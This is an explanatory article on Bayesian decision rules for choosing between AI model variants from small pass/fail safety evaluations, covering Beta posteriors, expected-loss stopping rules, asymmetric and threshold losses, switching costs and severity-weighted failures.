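# Bayesian decision rules for choosing between AI model variants on a safety pass rate with few test items

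## What is being decided when a variant is chosen on a safety pass rate?

A Bayesian decision rule for choosing between versions of an AI model turns test results into a probability distribution for how good each version is, then picks the action with the lowest expected loss under those distributions. Drug screening programmes use the same method to pick compounds, and web companies use it to pick page designs. In the case considered here, a developer has two candidate versions of a language model, a safety test that each answer either passes or fails, and the money to grade a few hundred answers. The developer has to decide which version to release, if any.

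A *variant* is one candidate version that the developer could ship, such as a checkpoint saved partway through training or the same model after a different round of fine-tuning. Large developers have many variants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

An *item* is one test prompt or task, and a grader (a person or, quite often, another model) marks the answer to it as a pass or a fail. In Anthropic's main test of this kind, the items are harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, and an answer passes if it does not facilitate the requested harm. Anthropic chose to apply this standard strictly, and its grader flagged many answers for containing procedural detail even though they actively discouraged drug use. A pass rate therefore depends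 on the grader, and the grader can be wrong. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that statistical tests on a model grader's raw verdicts produce too many false positives. For pass/fail scores, closer agreement with human raters lowers that risk without removing it. The calculations below assume the verdicts are correct, but a real developer would have to check them against human labels.

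The pass rate is computed from only a few hundred answers because good items are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives examples from capability testing. The FrontierMath benchmark took more than 60 mathematicians and has around 300 problems, and a set of 510 labelled contracts cost an estimated $2 million. Grading is similarly expensive for a safety test on which a specialist has to read every answer, and it has to be repeated for each new variant.

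The developer wants to know each variant's *pass rate*, the probability that it passes an item drawn from the whole population of items the test stands for. The developer can't see this directly and sees only the *observed pass rate*, the share of the test items that the variant passed. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, makes a closely related distinction between benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed questions in a test) and generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the test items are only a sample. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of that work, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy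 is the one that matters for a shipping decision, because users will send prompts that are not among the 200 in the test.

### The actions, and two questions inside them

The developer can ship A, ship B, ship neither, or test more items and decide later. Statisticians call this a *ranking and selection* problem. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) uses a version from earlier work by Frazier and colleagues, in which an experimenter divides a fixed number of noisy measurements among candidates of unknown quality, and a decision maker then deploys one candidate or keeps a default. For a model developer, the default is usually the model already in service, so "ship neither" means keeping that model, whatever its pass rate.

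The decision maker in that paper deploys the best-looking candidate among those that are eligible, and keeps the default if none is. A candidate can therefore win the comparison without being deployed. People often confuse the question of which variant is safer with the question of whether either is safe enough. Finding the safer variant requires no outside standard, so a variant can win by 70% to 60% and still be too unsafe to ship. Deciding whether a variant is safe enough requires a *safety bar*, a fixed minimum pass rate that it must reach whatever the other one scores.

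The two questions can also need very different amounts of evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) addresses the second question for tests that find no failures. Suppose that deploying an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. By the paper's calculation, the developer then needs at least 915 clean tests for a harm rate of one in a hundred, and at least 92,097 for a rate of one in ten thousand. Two hundred items can reveal a gap of several points between two variants, but they are close to useless for assessing a failure that occurs once in ten thousand requests.

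### A running example

In a hypothetical test of 200 items, variant A passes 188 and variant B passes 194, so their observed pass rates are 94% and 97%, three points apart (a *point* is one percentage point of pass rate). A fails twelve items and B fails six. Failing half as often sounds like a large improvement, but the difference is only six answers.

We first assume, for simplicity, that results are independent, so a failure on one item gives no information about the next, and A's results give none about B's. Real tests tend to violate both parts of this assumption, because they include rewordings of the same scenario and usually give both variants the same items.

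If the answers are independent, each is a *Bernoulli trial* that passes with probability $\theta$, the variant's pass rate. The probability of a particular sequence of $s$ passes and $f$ failures is then $\theta^s(1-\theta)^f$.

The Bayesian step is to give $\theta$ itself a probability distribution. The *prior* is the distribution before the test and the *posterior* is the distribution after it. For an unknown quantity between 0 and 1 the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is

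$$p(\theta) \propto \theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}.$$

The two parameters act like counts, $a$ for passes and $b$ for failures. The mean is $a/(a+b)$, and the distribution gets narrower as $a+b$ grows. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data:

$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\times\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{f}=\theta^{a+s-1}(1-\theta)^{b+f-1}.$$

The right-hand side is another Beta density, so the update just changes Beta($a$, $b$) to Beta($a$ + passes, $b$ + fails), which you can do by hand. Statisticians call this the Beta-Binomial model.

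Both variants start from Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the test. This prior is the usual starting point, though it is an odd assumption about a model that has just had safety training, and the choice of prior matters when failures are rare. The posteriors are Beta(189, 13) for A and Beta(195, 7) for B. A Beta($a$, $b$) distribution with mean $m$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(a+b+1)}$.

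| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes out of 200 | 188 | 194 |
| Observed pass rate | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Posterior | Beta(189, 13) | Beta(195, 7) |
| Posterior mean | 93.56% | 96.53% |
| Posterior standard deviation | 1.72 points | 1.28 points |
| Central 95% of the posterior | 89.8% to 96.5% | 93.6% to 98.6% |
| Usual normal-theory 95% interval | 90.7% to 97.3% | 94.6% to 99.4% |

Both posterior means are a little under half a percentage point below the observed rates, because the uniform prior amounts to adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each variant's results. When both variants are tested on the same number of items, this cannot change which variant is ahead. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a uniform prior, ranking models by posterior mean gives the same order as ranking them by plain average at any sample size.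 A developer who only wants to know which variant leads can therefore skip the Bayesian calculation, though the posterior also gives the spread around each mean.

Whether a variant is "safe enough" also depends on the spread. The posterior probability of clearing a 95% safety bar is 88% for B and 21% for A. Raising the bar to 98% lowers B's probability to 11%, but doesn't change B's lead over A.

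### Why the usual error bar fails near 100%

When evaluators print an error bar, they typically get it from the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. With $\hat\theta$ for the observed pass rate and $N$ for the number of items, the 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/N}.$$

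When every item passes, the square root in the normal formula is zero, so a variant that passes 20 items out of 20 gets an interval from 100% to 100%, the same as one that passes 20,000 out of 20,000. The Beta posterior after 20 out of 20 has its central 95% between 83.9% and 99.9%, which is much more reasonable. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) avoids the normal formula for the same reason when rates are near zero, where the formula likewise implies certainty "simply because no events were observed".

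The formula fails in a different way when the score is just short of perfect. On any test of 14 or more items, one, two or three failures put the upper end of the interval above 100%. This would happen to Variant B if three of its six failures had been passes.

In Anthropic's child-safety results, Claude Fable 5.1 has a harmless response rate of 99.90% (± 0.15%), a range that, taken literally, extends to 100.05%. The earlier Claude Opus 5 has a rate of 100% with no margin, so readers can't tell from that figure how many failures might occur in the next few thousand requests.

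A less visible breakdown concerns *coverage*, which is how often an interval contains the true value over many repeated tests. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by simulation. They drew 100 pass rates from the uniform distribution and, for each, generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. Because they knew the true pass rates, they could count how often each type of interval contained them. At 100 items, the nominal 95% normal-theory interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed answers, also fell short. Intervals from the Beta posterior performed well even on the small tests, as did the *Wilson score interval*, a 1927 formula that calculates the variance at each candidate pass rate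 instead of at the observed one.

This design favors the Beta interval, because the simulated pass rates came from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes as its prior, and a Bayesian interval with the right prior has correct average coverage more or less by construction. Bowyer and colleagues tested for this by drawing the pass rates from other distributions while keeping the uniform prior for inference. The Beta intervals were then too wide on small tests, but the problem faded fairly quickly with more items. Results were much the same when the pass rate was fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. The Wilson interval, which uses no prior, also did well in the main simulation.

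The drop from 95% to 92.5% may understate the problem for safety tests, because it is an average over pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and safety tests mostly have pass rates near one end of that range. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) maps coverage against pass rate and test size, and the normal-theory interval does particularly badly where items are few and pass rates are high. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage on that map is 89%, for 11 items and a pass rate of 95%.

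The binomial distribution gives the exact coverage for variant B. Suppose its true pass rate is 97% and the developer runs 200 items. The normal-theory interval then contains 97% in 93.3% of such tests, so the overall shortfall is modest, but most of the misses are too high. In 5.9% of tests, the variant fails at most two items by luck and its interval lies entirely above its true pass rate. The interval lies entirely below that rate in only 0.8% of tests. The Beta interval has 94.4% coverage, and more of its misses are too low (4.0% of tests) than too high (1.6%). An interval that is too high makes a model look safer than it is, so the direction of the misses probably matters more here than the missing point or two of coverage.

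Estimating a single pass rate doesn't require a Bayesian analysis. Arawjo uses a frequentist framework and newer simulations of tests with 15 to 100 items, and recommends the Wilson interval for single pass/fail rates while strongly advising against the bootstrap. In the running example, the Wilson and Beta intervals agree to within a tenth of a percentage point for both variants.

Even with a reasonable interval for each variant, a developer needs a rule for choosing between them. Hariri and colleagues propose declaring no winner while the intervals overlap. A's interval reaches 96.5% and B's starts at 93.6%, so the example is a tie under that rule. This seems sensible for a leaderboard, where declaring a tie does no harm. But a developer with a release date has to decide what to do. The evidence favours B, and how strong it needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong choice would do. Expected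 loss averages that harm over the posterior.

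## How do pass counts become an expected loss and a stopping rule?

The loss from shipping a variant is the amount by which its true pass rate falls below the other's, or zero if it doesn't. With $A$ and $B$ denoting the unknown pass rates, the loss is $\max(A-B,0)$ for shipping B and $\max(B-A,0)$ for shipping A. If the true rates were 96% for A and 95% for B, shipping B would lose one percentage point and shipping A would lose nothing.

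The developer doesn't know the true rates but does have a posterior for each. The *expected loss* of shipping B is the average of its loss over both posteriors:

$$E[\max(A-B,0)]=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \max(x-y,0)\,p_A(x)\,p_B(y)\,dx\,dy.$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two posterior densities, and multiplying them relies on the two variants' results being independent.

The stopping rule also uses a *tolerance* $\varepsilon$, an expected loss small enough for the developer to accept. The developer fixes it before testing, grades some items, and computes the expected loss of shipping each variant. If the smaller loss is below $\varepsilon$, the developer stops testing and ships the variant with that loss. Otherwise, the developer grades more items and recomputes both losses. Chris Stucchio published this rule in 2014 for A/B tests, in which a website shows two versions of a page to different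 visitors and counts how many buy or sign up. He called the tolerance the "threshold of caring".

For any pair of pass rates $A$ and $B$, $\max(B-A,0)-\max(A-B,0)=B-A$. Averaging both sides over the posterior shows that the two expected losses differ by the gap between the posterior means, so the variant with the higher posterior mean has the lower expected loss. With equal numbers of items and the same prior, that is the variant with more passes, so the developer needs the expected loss only to decide whether they have tested enough to ship it.

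### The probability that one variant beats the other

The exact formula for the expected loss is built from a simpler quantity, the posterior probability that one pass rate exceeds the other. Let $X$ have a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution and $Y$ a Beta($c$, $d$) distribution, and let $h(a,b,c,d)$ be the probability that $X$ is greater than $Y$. Stucchio at first computed his integrals numerically. Miller (2015), in *Formulas for Bayesian A/B Testing*, gives an exact sum for whole-number parameters:

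$$h(a,b,c,d)=1-\sum_{j=0}^{c-1}\frac{\mathrm{B}(a+j,\,b+d)}{(d+j)\,\mathrm{B}(1+j,\,d)\,\mathrm{B}(a,b)}.$$

The upright $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function, a ratio of factorials that has nothing to do with variant B: $\mathrm{B}(p,q)=(p-1)!\,(q-1)!/(p+q-1)!$ for whole numbers.

With A as $X$ and B as $Y$, this sum has 195 terms, roughly one for every item B passed. Miller also gives equivalent versions that run over the other parameters, and on a safety test the convenient one runs over failures, because there are so few of them:

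$$h(a,b,c,d)=\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\frac{\mathrm{B}(b+i,\,a+c)}{(c+i)\,\mathrm{B}(1+i,\,c)\,\mathrm{B}(a,b)}.$$

That leaves seven terms. The probability that $Y$ is below $x$ equals the probability that a variant with pass rate $x$ gets $c$ passes before its $d$-th failure. The sum is therefore the probability that A, run on new items, would reach 195 passes before its seventh failure, and term $i$ is the probability that it does so with exactly $i$ failures. The terms rise from 0.0001 for no failures to 0.033 for six and add up to 0.078, so the probability that A beats B is 7.8%, and the probability that B beats A is 92.2%.

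(Miller recommends doing this with logarithms, since factorials of this size overflow on a computer. The sums also need whole-number parameters, so a prior such as Beta(0.5, 0.5) calls for numerical integration or simulation.)

### From the probability to the expected loss

Stucchio turned Miller's result into an exact expected loss with a short piece of algebra. Where $x$ is below $y$ the loss is zero, so only the region with $x>y$ contributes, and there the loss is $x-y$. The integral splits into an $x$ part minus a $y$ part. Multiplying the Beta($a$, $b$) density by $x$ raises one exponent by one, which gives the Beta($a+1$, $b$) density times a constant:

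$$x\cdot\frac{x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}}{\mathrm{B}(a,b)}=\frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{x^{a}(1-x)^{b-1}}{\mathrm{B}(a+1,b)}.$$

The $x$ part is therefore $a/(a+b)$ times the probability that a Beta($a+1$, $b$) variable exceeds $Y$. The $y$ part works the same way, so that

$$E[\max(X-Y,0)]=\frac{a}{a+b}\,h(a+1,b,c,d)-\frac{c}{c+d}\,h(a,b,c+1,d).$$

The 2014 post leaves the $-1$ out of the exponents and has one sign reversed. The version here uses the standard Beta density, as Stucchio did a year later.

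For the running example, the expected loss of shipping B is

$$0.93564\times 0.080107-0.96535\times 0.076847\approx 0.00077,$$

or 0.077 points. This is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so rounding early can ruin it. The expected loss of shipping A needs no second calculation. It is larger by the gap between the posterior means, 2.97 points, which makes 3.05.

| | Ship A | Ship B |
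|---|---|---|
| Probability that the other variant is better | 92.2% | 7.8% |
| Average loss if the other variant is better | 3.31 points | 0.98 points |
| Expected loss | 3.05 points | 0.077 points |

B's expected loss of 0.077 points is below the tolerance of 0.1 points, so testing stops and B ships. That loss means an average of 77 more failures per 100,000 prompts like those in the test than if the better variant were always chosen.

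But a single different answer or grading error could have changed the decision. If B had failed seven items instead of six, its expected loss would have been 0.138 points and the rule would have required more testing.

### What the tolerance limits

The tolerance applies to the loss averaged over every case, including the many in which the choice is right and the loss is zero. *Bayesian A/B Testing at VWO* (Stucchio, 2015) describes it as the loss one would expect "given that the choice is wrong", which doesn't match the paper's own formula. In the running example, if shipping B is a mistake, the average loss is 0.98 points, nearly ten times the tolerance. The rule still allows shipping B because that mistake is unlikely. A developer who couldn't accept a one-point drop at any probability would need a different loss function.

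There is no standard value for $\varepsilon$. Stucchio sets it at 0.002 in an example where someone tests two button colours, hoping for a 10% improvement and not minding a 0.2% loss. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, used 0.0001 when they tested the rule on simulated pages with a 10% conversion rate. On a pass rate, those values would be 0.2 and 0.01 percentage points, so the 0.1 points used here falls between them. It is reasonable because it is small next to failure rates of 3% to 6%. If both variants failed about one item in a thousand, 0.1 points would be as large as the entire failure rate, and the rule could accept a variant that fails twice as often as the other.

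A few hundred items can also be far too few to meet a small tolerance. A tie takes the most items to resolve. If both variants pass 95% of $N$ items each, the expected loss of shipping either one is roughly $\sqrt{0.95\times0.05/(\pi N)}$. This is about 0.9 percentage points at 200 items and doesn't fall to 0.1 until each variant has answered around 15,000. (Stucchio's worst-case formula requires four times as many, because it bounds the loss by the average absolute difference between the variants, which in a tie is double the expected loss.) So a developer with 200 items and a tolerance of 0.1 points can expect to reach a decision only if the variants' pass rates differ substantially, as those of A and B did.

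### Three other ways to calculate it

Sometimes one side of the comparison is a known number. It might be the pass rate of a model that has been in service long enough for its record to be precise, or it might be a safety bar. Maharaj and colleagues give the formula for this case. For a variant with posterior Beta($a$, $b$) and a fixed rate $r$, the expected shortfall is

$$E[\max(r-\theta,0)]=r\,I_r(a,b)-\frac{a}{a+b}\,I_r(a+1,b).$$

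$I_r(a,b)$ is the regularized incomplete beta function, which gives the posterior probability that the pass rate lies below $r$. Most spreadsheets provide it as the cumulative Beta distribution. Against a 95% safety bar, the expected shortfall is 1.59 points for A and 0.105 points for B. If a developer applied the same 0.1-point tolerance to the bar, B would narrowly miss it, even though B has already won the comparison with A.

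A quicker method treats the difference $B-A$ as normally distributed. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, use a normal posterior throughout, which is sensible for websites with thousands of visitors. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the difference, so that $s^2$ is the sum of the two posterior variances, and let $z$ be the gap between the posterior means divided by $s$. Then

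$$P(B\text{ beats }A)\approx\Phi(z),\qquad E[\max(A-B,0)]\approx s\,[\varphi(z)-z\,\Phi(-z)],$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. In the running example $s$ is 2.15 points and $z$ is 1.38, which gives 91.7% and 0.082 points. That's closer to the exact 92.2% and 0.077 than one might expect so near to 100%. Both posteriors have a longer tail on the low side, and subtracting one from the other cancels some of the skew. The approximation is still off by about 6% on the expected loss, enough to flip a decision that lies close to the tolerance.

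The most flexible method is Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Draw a pass rate for A at random from Beta(189, 13) and one for B from Beta(195, 7).
2. Record $A-B$ if A's draw is higher, and zero if it isn't.
3. Repeat many times and average the recorded values.

The average estimates the expected loss of shipping B, and the share of draws in which B is higher estimates P(B beats A). With 10,000 draws, the random error in the expected loss is about 0.004 points, and with a million it is about 0.0004. The testing company VWO uses as many as seven million draws. Simulation works for any prior and any loss function, so it is the natural default for a developer who expects to change either. The sample code in Stucchio's 2015 paper instead divides the range of each pass rate into 100 steps of one point each. That is ten times the tolerance here, so anyone copying the code for a safety test should use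 a much finer grid.

### When the probability and the expected loss disagree

A rule that ships B once P(B beats A) is high enough doesn't require an expected loss, but this probability, as Stucchio put it, "treats all errors as equally bad". A chance that B is worse by a hundredth of a point lowers it as much as an equal chance that B is worse by ten points.

Two examples that VWO used to explain its software have the same P(B beats A), 50%, but different expected losses. In the first, from VWO's announcement (2015), there is a 50% chance that pages A and B are equal and a 50% chance that B is better. Choosing B can't lose anything, so its expected loss is zero. In the second, from a later explanation, there is a 50% chance that A is 10% better and a 50% chance that B is 10% better. Choosing B now has an expected loss of 5%, and VWO advises continuing the test.

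The two measures can rank the variants differently. Suppose A has passed 950 of 1,000 items and B has passed 15 of 15. Starting from uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(951, 51) and Beta(16, 1), and B has a 56% probability of being the better variant. But B's posterior is very wide, so if B is worse, it could be much worse. The expected loss is 2.4 points from shipping B and 1.6 from shipping A, which makes A the better choice by expected loss. Both losses are far above a tolerance of 0.1 points, however, so under the rule the developer would keep testing B. The two rankings can't differ when the variants have the same uniform prior and have been tested on the same number of items, because the variant with more passes then leads on both measures.

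In *Save money on A/B testing by asking the right question*, Cook suggests calculating the probability that B beats A by some worthwhile margin. In the running example, the probability that B is better by at least one point is a bit over 80%. This helps when a tiny gain wouldn't justify the expense or effort of switching variants. But this probability doesn't distinguish between falling just short of the margin and falling far below it.

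### More than two variants

With three or more candidates, the loss from shipping one of them is the gap between it and whichever is truly best. For B against A and C, that is

$$\max(A-B,\;C-B,\;0),$$

and the rule otherwise stays the same. The developer computes an expected loss for every variant and stops when at least one is below the tolerance.

Adding a third variant can reverse a decision to ship. Suppose variant C passes 193 of its 200 items, one fewer than B. Compared with C alone, shipping B has an expected loss of 0.52 points, because the test barely distinguishes the two. The three-way loss is at least that large and at most the sum of the two pairwise losses, so it lies between 0.52 and 0.59 points. That is about five times the tolerance, whereas B was within the tolerance when A was its only rival.

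Computation also gets harder with more variants. Miller gives exact formulas for the probability that one variant beats two or three others, but they need double and triple sums. A grid with 100 steps per variant has a million cells for three variants and 100 million for four. Simulation scales much better, since each extra variant adds only one random draw per round.

Expected loss has its clearest advantage over the probability of being best when several good variants are nearly tied. If B and C are really equally safe, neither is likely to reach a 95% probability of being best, however many items the developer buys. But their expected losses keep falling, so the rule eventually allows the developer to ship either.

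### Where the rule came from and what its proponents claimed

Stucchio had run A/B tests at AOL Patch, where colleagues kept asking him for the probability that version B was better than version A, which his significance tests couldn't provide. In his 2014 post, he claimed two main advantages for the new rule over Student's t-test: a tester could stop early if there was a clear winner and continue otherwise, and the outputs meant something to the people reading them. The second claim holds up well, but the first depends on what happens when someone checks the results repeatedly, which is a separate problem.

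VWO hired Stucchio and built the rule into its product in 2015. In its launch announcement, VWO promised to cut average testing time by up to 50% and said the software was faster because it looked for a choice that is safe to make instead of proof that one page is better. Writing for VWO, Stucchio compared this to trading stocks, where buying a share that stays flat loses nothing. Similarly, he wrote, the rule might produce more false positives, but "only false positives that won't hurt the bottom line".

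Stucchio's published evidence for the rule's speed is weaker than the announcement suggests. He simulated 400 tests of a sales page with a 5% conversion rate against one with 6%. The rule needed about 3,000 data points on average and picked the right page 95.75% of the time, while a standard calculator gave a required sample size of 4,250 per page. But these were tests of revenue, and he attributed most of the saving to modelling the distribution of sales exactly. He said a frequentist method with the same model could probably do as well. When he drew the sale prices from a distribution the model didn't assume, 19% of the tests had not finished after 8,000 data points. He counted those as wrong, and accuracy fell to 81%.

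The claim that false positives are harmless also holds only if launching a variant carries little or no penalty. In simulations by Schultzberg and Frånberg, the rule had the lowest average loss of the methods they compared when launching a variant with no real effect carried no penalty, but not once the penalty reached about 2% of the size of a typical real effect. The penalty for releasing a new model variant is usually larger than that.

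VWO's documentation describes two conditions for declaring a variation the winner. Its expected loss must be below a tolerance, which the software calculates from the existing page's conversion rate, the weekly number of visitors and a constant. It must also have at least a 95% probability of beating all the other variations. Variant B would meet the first condition but not the second, because its probability is 92.2%, so the developer would still be testing under VWO's rule.

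## Which loss function fits a safety decision?

Variant B meets one of VWO's two conditions and misses the other because only expected loss depends on the size of a mistake. A developer could choose many other loss functions, and the choice can change the decision for the same test results. In every row of this table, A has failed 12 of its 200 items, B has failed six, and the tolerance is 0.1 points.

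| What a mistake costs | Decision |
|---|---|
| The points of pass rate given up | Ship B |
| The same, but A is already in service, and replacing it with a worse variant costs 20 times as much as missing a better one | B looks better, but keep testing |
| Shipping a variant below a 95% safety bar costs 20 times as much as holding back one that meets it | Ship neither |
| The points given up, but replacing A costs as much as half a point of pass rate | B looks better, but keep testing |
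| Grave failures count 20 times as much as mild ones, and B has the only grave one | A looks better |

The first row is the linear loss from the stopping rule. It suits a choice between two new variants when one has to ship, releasing either costs the same, and all failures are about equally harmful. Real release decisions often don't meet all of these conditions.

### Replacing a model that is already in service

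Suppose A is the current model and B is a candidate to replace it. If B is less safe, shipping it exposes users to failures they wouldn't otherwise have seen. If B is safer, keeping A only delays an improvement. A developer who thinks the first mistake is $k$ times as bad, point for point, can use an asymmetric loss: $k\max(A-B,0)$ for shipping B and $\max(B-A,0)$ for keeping A. (If both variants are new, there is no such asymmetry, because either mistake means shipping the less safe of the two.)

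The expected losses are then $0.077k$ points for shipping B and 3.05 points for keeping A, so B remains the better choice until $k$ reaches about 40. The decision to stop testing is much more sensitive to $k$. If the tolerance stays at 0.1 points and applies to the weighted loss, B meets it only while $k$ is below 1.3. At $k=20$, the expected loss of shipping B is 1.5 points, so the developer needs more test items even though B still has the lower expected loss.

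Multiplying by $k$ treats small and large drops in safety alike. A developer who mainly fears a large drop could square the loss instead, so that a two-point drop counts four times as much as a one-point drop. Squaring strengthens the case for B because, if A is the better variant, it is probably only slightly better. A's expected squared loss is more than 90 times B's.

Conventional significance tests imply a very large $k$. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews Tetenov's work on choosing between a status quo and an innovation. Tetenov looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the average loss over repeated experiments. By this criterion, a one-sided test at the 5% level is the best rule if adopting a worse innovation is about 102 times as bad as missing an equally large improvement. For a 1% test, the ratio is about 970. Averaging over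 a posterior with a flat prior, instead of taking the worst case, gives a ratio of about 80 for the 5% test. In the running example, the p-value is about 7%, so the 5% test would keep A. A developer who thinks the right ratio is closer to 10 should ship B if no more testing is possible.

### A fixed safety bar

None of these losses takes account of whether B is safe enough to ship at all. With a safety bar, the developer can ignore A and consider two possible mistakes. Shipping a variant whose pass rate is below the bar costs $K_1$, and holding back a variant that meets the bar costs $K_2$. Let $p$ be the posterior probability that the variant's pass rate is at or above the bar. Shipping has an expected cost of $K_1(1-p)$ and holding back has an expected cost of $K_2\,p$, so the developer should ship when

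$$K_1(1-p)<K_2\,p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{K_1}{K_1+K_2}.$$

If shipping an unsafe variant is 20 times as bad as holding back a safe one, a variant ships only if its probability of being safe is above 20/21, or 95.2%. If "safe" means a true pass rate of at least 95%, that probability is 87.9% for B and about 21% for A, so neither ships, even though B is the better of the two. B would ship only if shipping an unsafe variant were less than about 7.3 times as bad as holding back a safe one.

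*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses the same rule in terms of odds: deploy when the odds that the model is unsafe are no greater than one over the cost ratio. The ratio translates directly into a number of failures. For 200 items, a uniform prior and a 95% bar, the limits are:

| Cost ratio $K_1:K_2$ | Required probability of meeting the bar | Most failures allowed in 200 items |
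|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50.0% | 9 |
| 5:1 | 83.3% | 6 |
| 10:1 | 90.9% | 5 |
| 20:1 | 95.2% | 4 |
| 100:1 | 99.0% | 3 |

The exact ratio matters less than the position of the bar. Going from 20:1 to 100:1 removes only one allowed failure, because in this range each extra failure roughly doubles or triples the probability that the variant is below the bar. Lowering the bar from 95% to 94% would raise B's probability of meeting it to 96.0%, which is enough for B to ship at 20:1.

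B is still much more likely than not to meet the bar, so holding it back doesn't mean that it is unsafe. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, make the same point about policy trials, where a failure to reject the status quo may reflect too little evidence rather than evidence in its favour. They treat collecting more data as a third option with its own cost. If B kept failing 3% of its items, it would have 12 failures after 400 items and a 96.5% probability of meeting the bar, which is enough at 20:1.

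This loss jumps at the bar, so a true pass rate of 94.9% incurs the same loss as 70%, while 95% incurs none. That makes sense if the bar is a contractual or legal requirement, but otherwise it is rather artificial. The developer could instead penalize each point below the bar and credit each point above it. B's expected shortfall is 0.105 points and its expected surplus is 1.64 points, so the developer would ship B if the penalty per point were up to about 16 times the credit. At 20:1, the developer would hold B back under either loss.

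The other weakness is that the bar doesn't account for the model already in service. If that model passes only 90% of items, holding B back leaves users with a model that is probably less safe than B. The developer should then set a higher $K_2$, or compare B with both the current model and the bar.

### The cost of switching

Replacing a model takes work even if the new one is exactly as safe. The new version needs checks in areas that this test doesn't cover, and customers may have to rewrite prompts that worked with the old one. A loss measured only in points of pass rate leaves this work out.

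This is why expected-loss stopping was no longer the best rule in Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulation once launching carried a small penalty. In the simulation, 70% of changes had no effect. The effects of the other 30% came from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, on a scale where individual observations have a standard deviation of 1. Each experiment could use up to 1,000 observations per version. The regret from each decision was the size of the effect if the choice was wrong and zero if it was right, plus a fixed penalty $s$ whenever the new version launched.

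Expected-loss stopping launched about half of all changes. This did no harm when the launch cost $s$ was zero, because launching a change with no effect then lost nothing. A more cautious rule launched a change only if the Bayes factor (how many times more probable the data are if the change has an effect than if it has none) exceeded 2. That rule launched about 18% of changes and had lower regret than expected-loss stopping once $s$ passed about 0.003, roughly 2% of the average size of a real effect. Stricter rules did best at higher launch costs.

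The expected-loss rule's lead was small even at $s=0$. Each rule's average regret rises with $s$ in proportion to the share of changes it launches, so the crossover point implies an initial lead of only about $(0.50-0.18)\times0.003\approx0.001$, well under 1% of a typical real effect. But the simulation's measure of regret didn't account for how many observations each rule used, so it didn't reward stopping early.

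The rule in the simulation ignored the switching cost $s$, so the result doesn't show that expected loss is a poor criterion. If the developer knew both pass rates, it would replace A only if B were better by more than $s$. The expected loss should therefore be $E[\max(A+s-B,0)]$ for shipping B and $E[\max(B-A-s,0)]$ for keeping A. With $s$ set to half a point, the expected loss of shipping B rises from 0.077 to about 0.13 points, and testing continues. If A and B are equally safe, enough testing under this loss will lead the developer to keep A, whereas the original rule would let either one ship.

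Schultzberg and Frånberg admit that "specifying costs honestly is not trivial". They think a launch cost of zero may be realistic for a reworded line of text but is questionable for a new feature or a component built on a language model.

### When some failures are worse than others

A pass rate counts a slightly careless answer and a usable set of instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Models with the same failure rate can differ a lot in how severe their failures are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) rated the severity of factual errors from 21 open-weight models on a scale of 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%. In Wang's fitted curves, the number of errors at or above a given severity fell by a factor of about 4.5 per point for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 per point for Ministral-14B, so a larger share of DeepSeek's errors were serious.

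Safety training can also make failures milder. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI used a reasoning model to grade harmful answers on four levels, based on how severe and how likely the harm was. Models trained to give a safe partial answer where older models refused outright produced fewer unsafe answers, and those answers tended to be less severe. A binary pass rate would not have shown the drop in severity.

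To include severity in the decision, the developer can count each mild failure as 1 and each grave failure as $w$. Suppose all 12 of A's failures are mild, while B has five mild failures and one grave one. With three possible outcomes (pass, mild failure, grave failure), the Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the Beta, and a uniform prior adds one imaginary answer of each type. The expected weighted failures per prompt are then

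$$\frac{13+w}{203}\ \text{for A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{6+2w}{203}\ \text{for B}.$$

B is better if $w$ is below 7, and A is better if it is above 7. At $w=20$, A has the equivalent of 16 mild failures per 100 prompts and B has 23.

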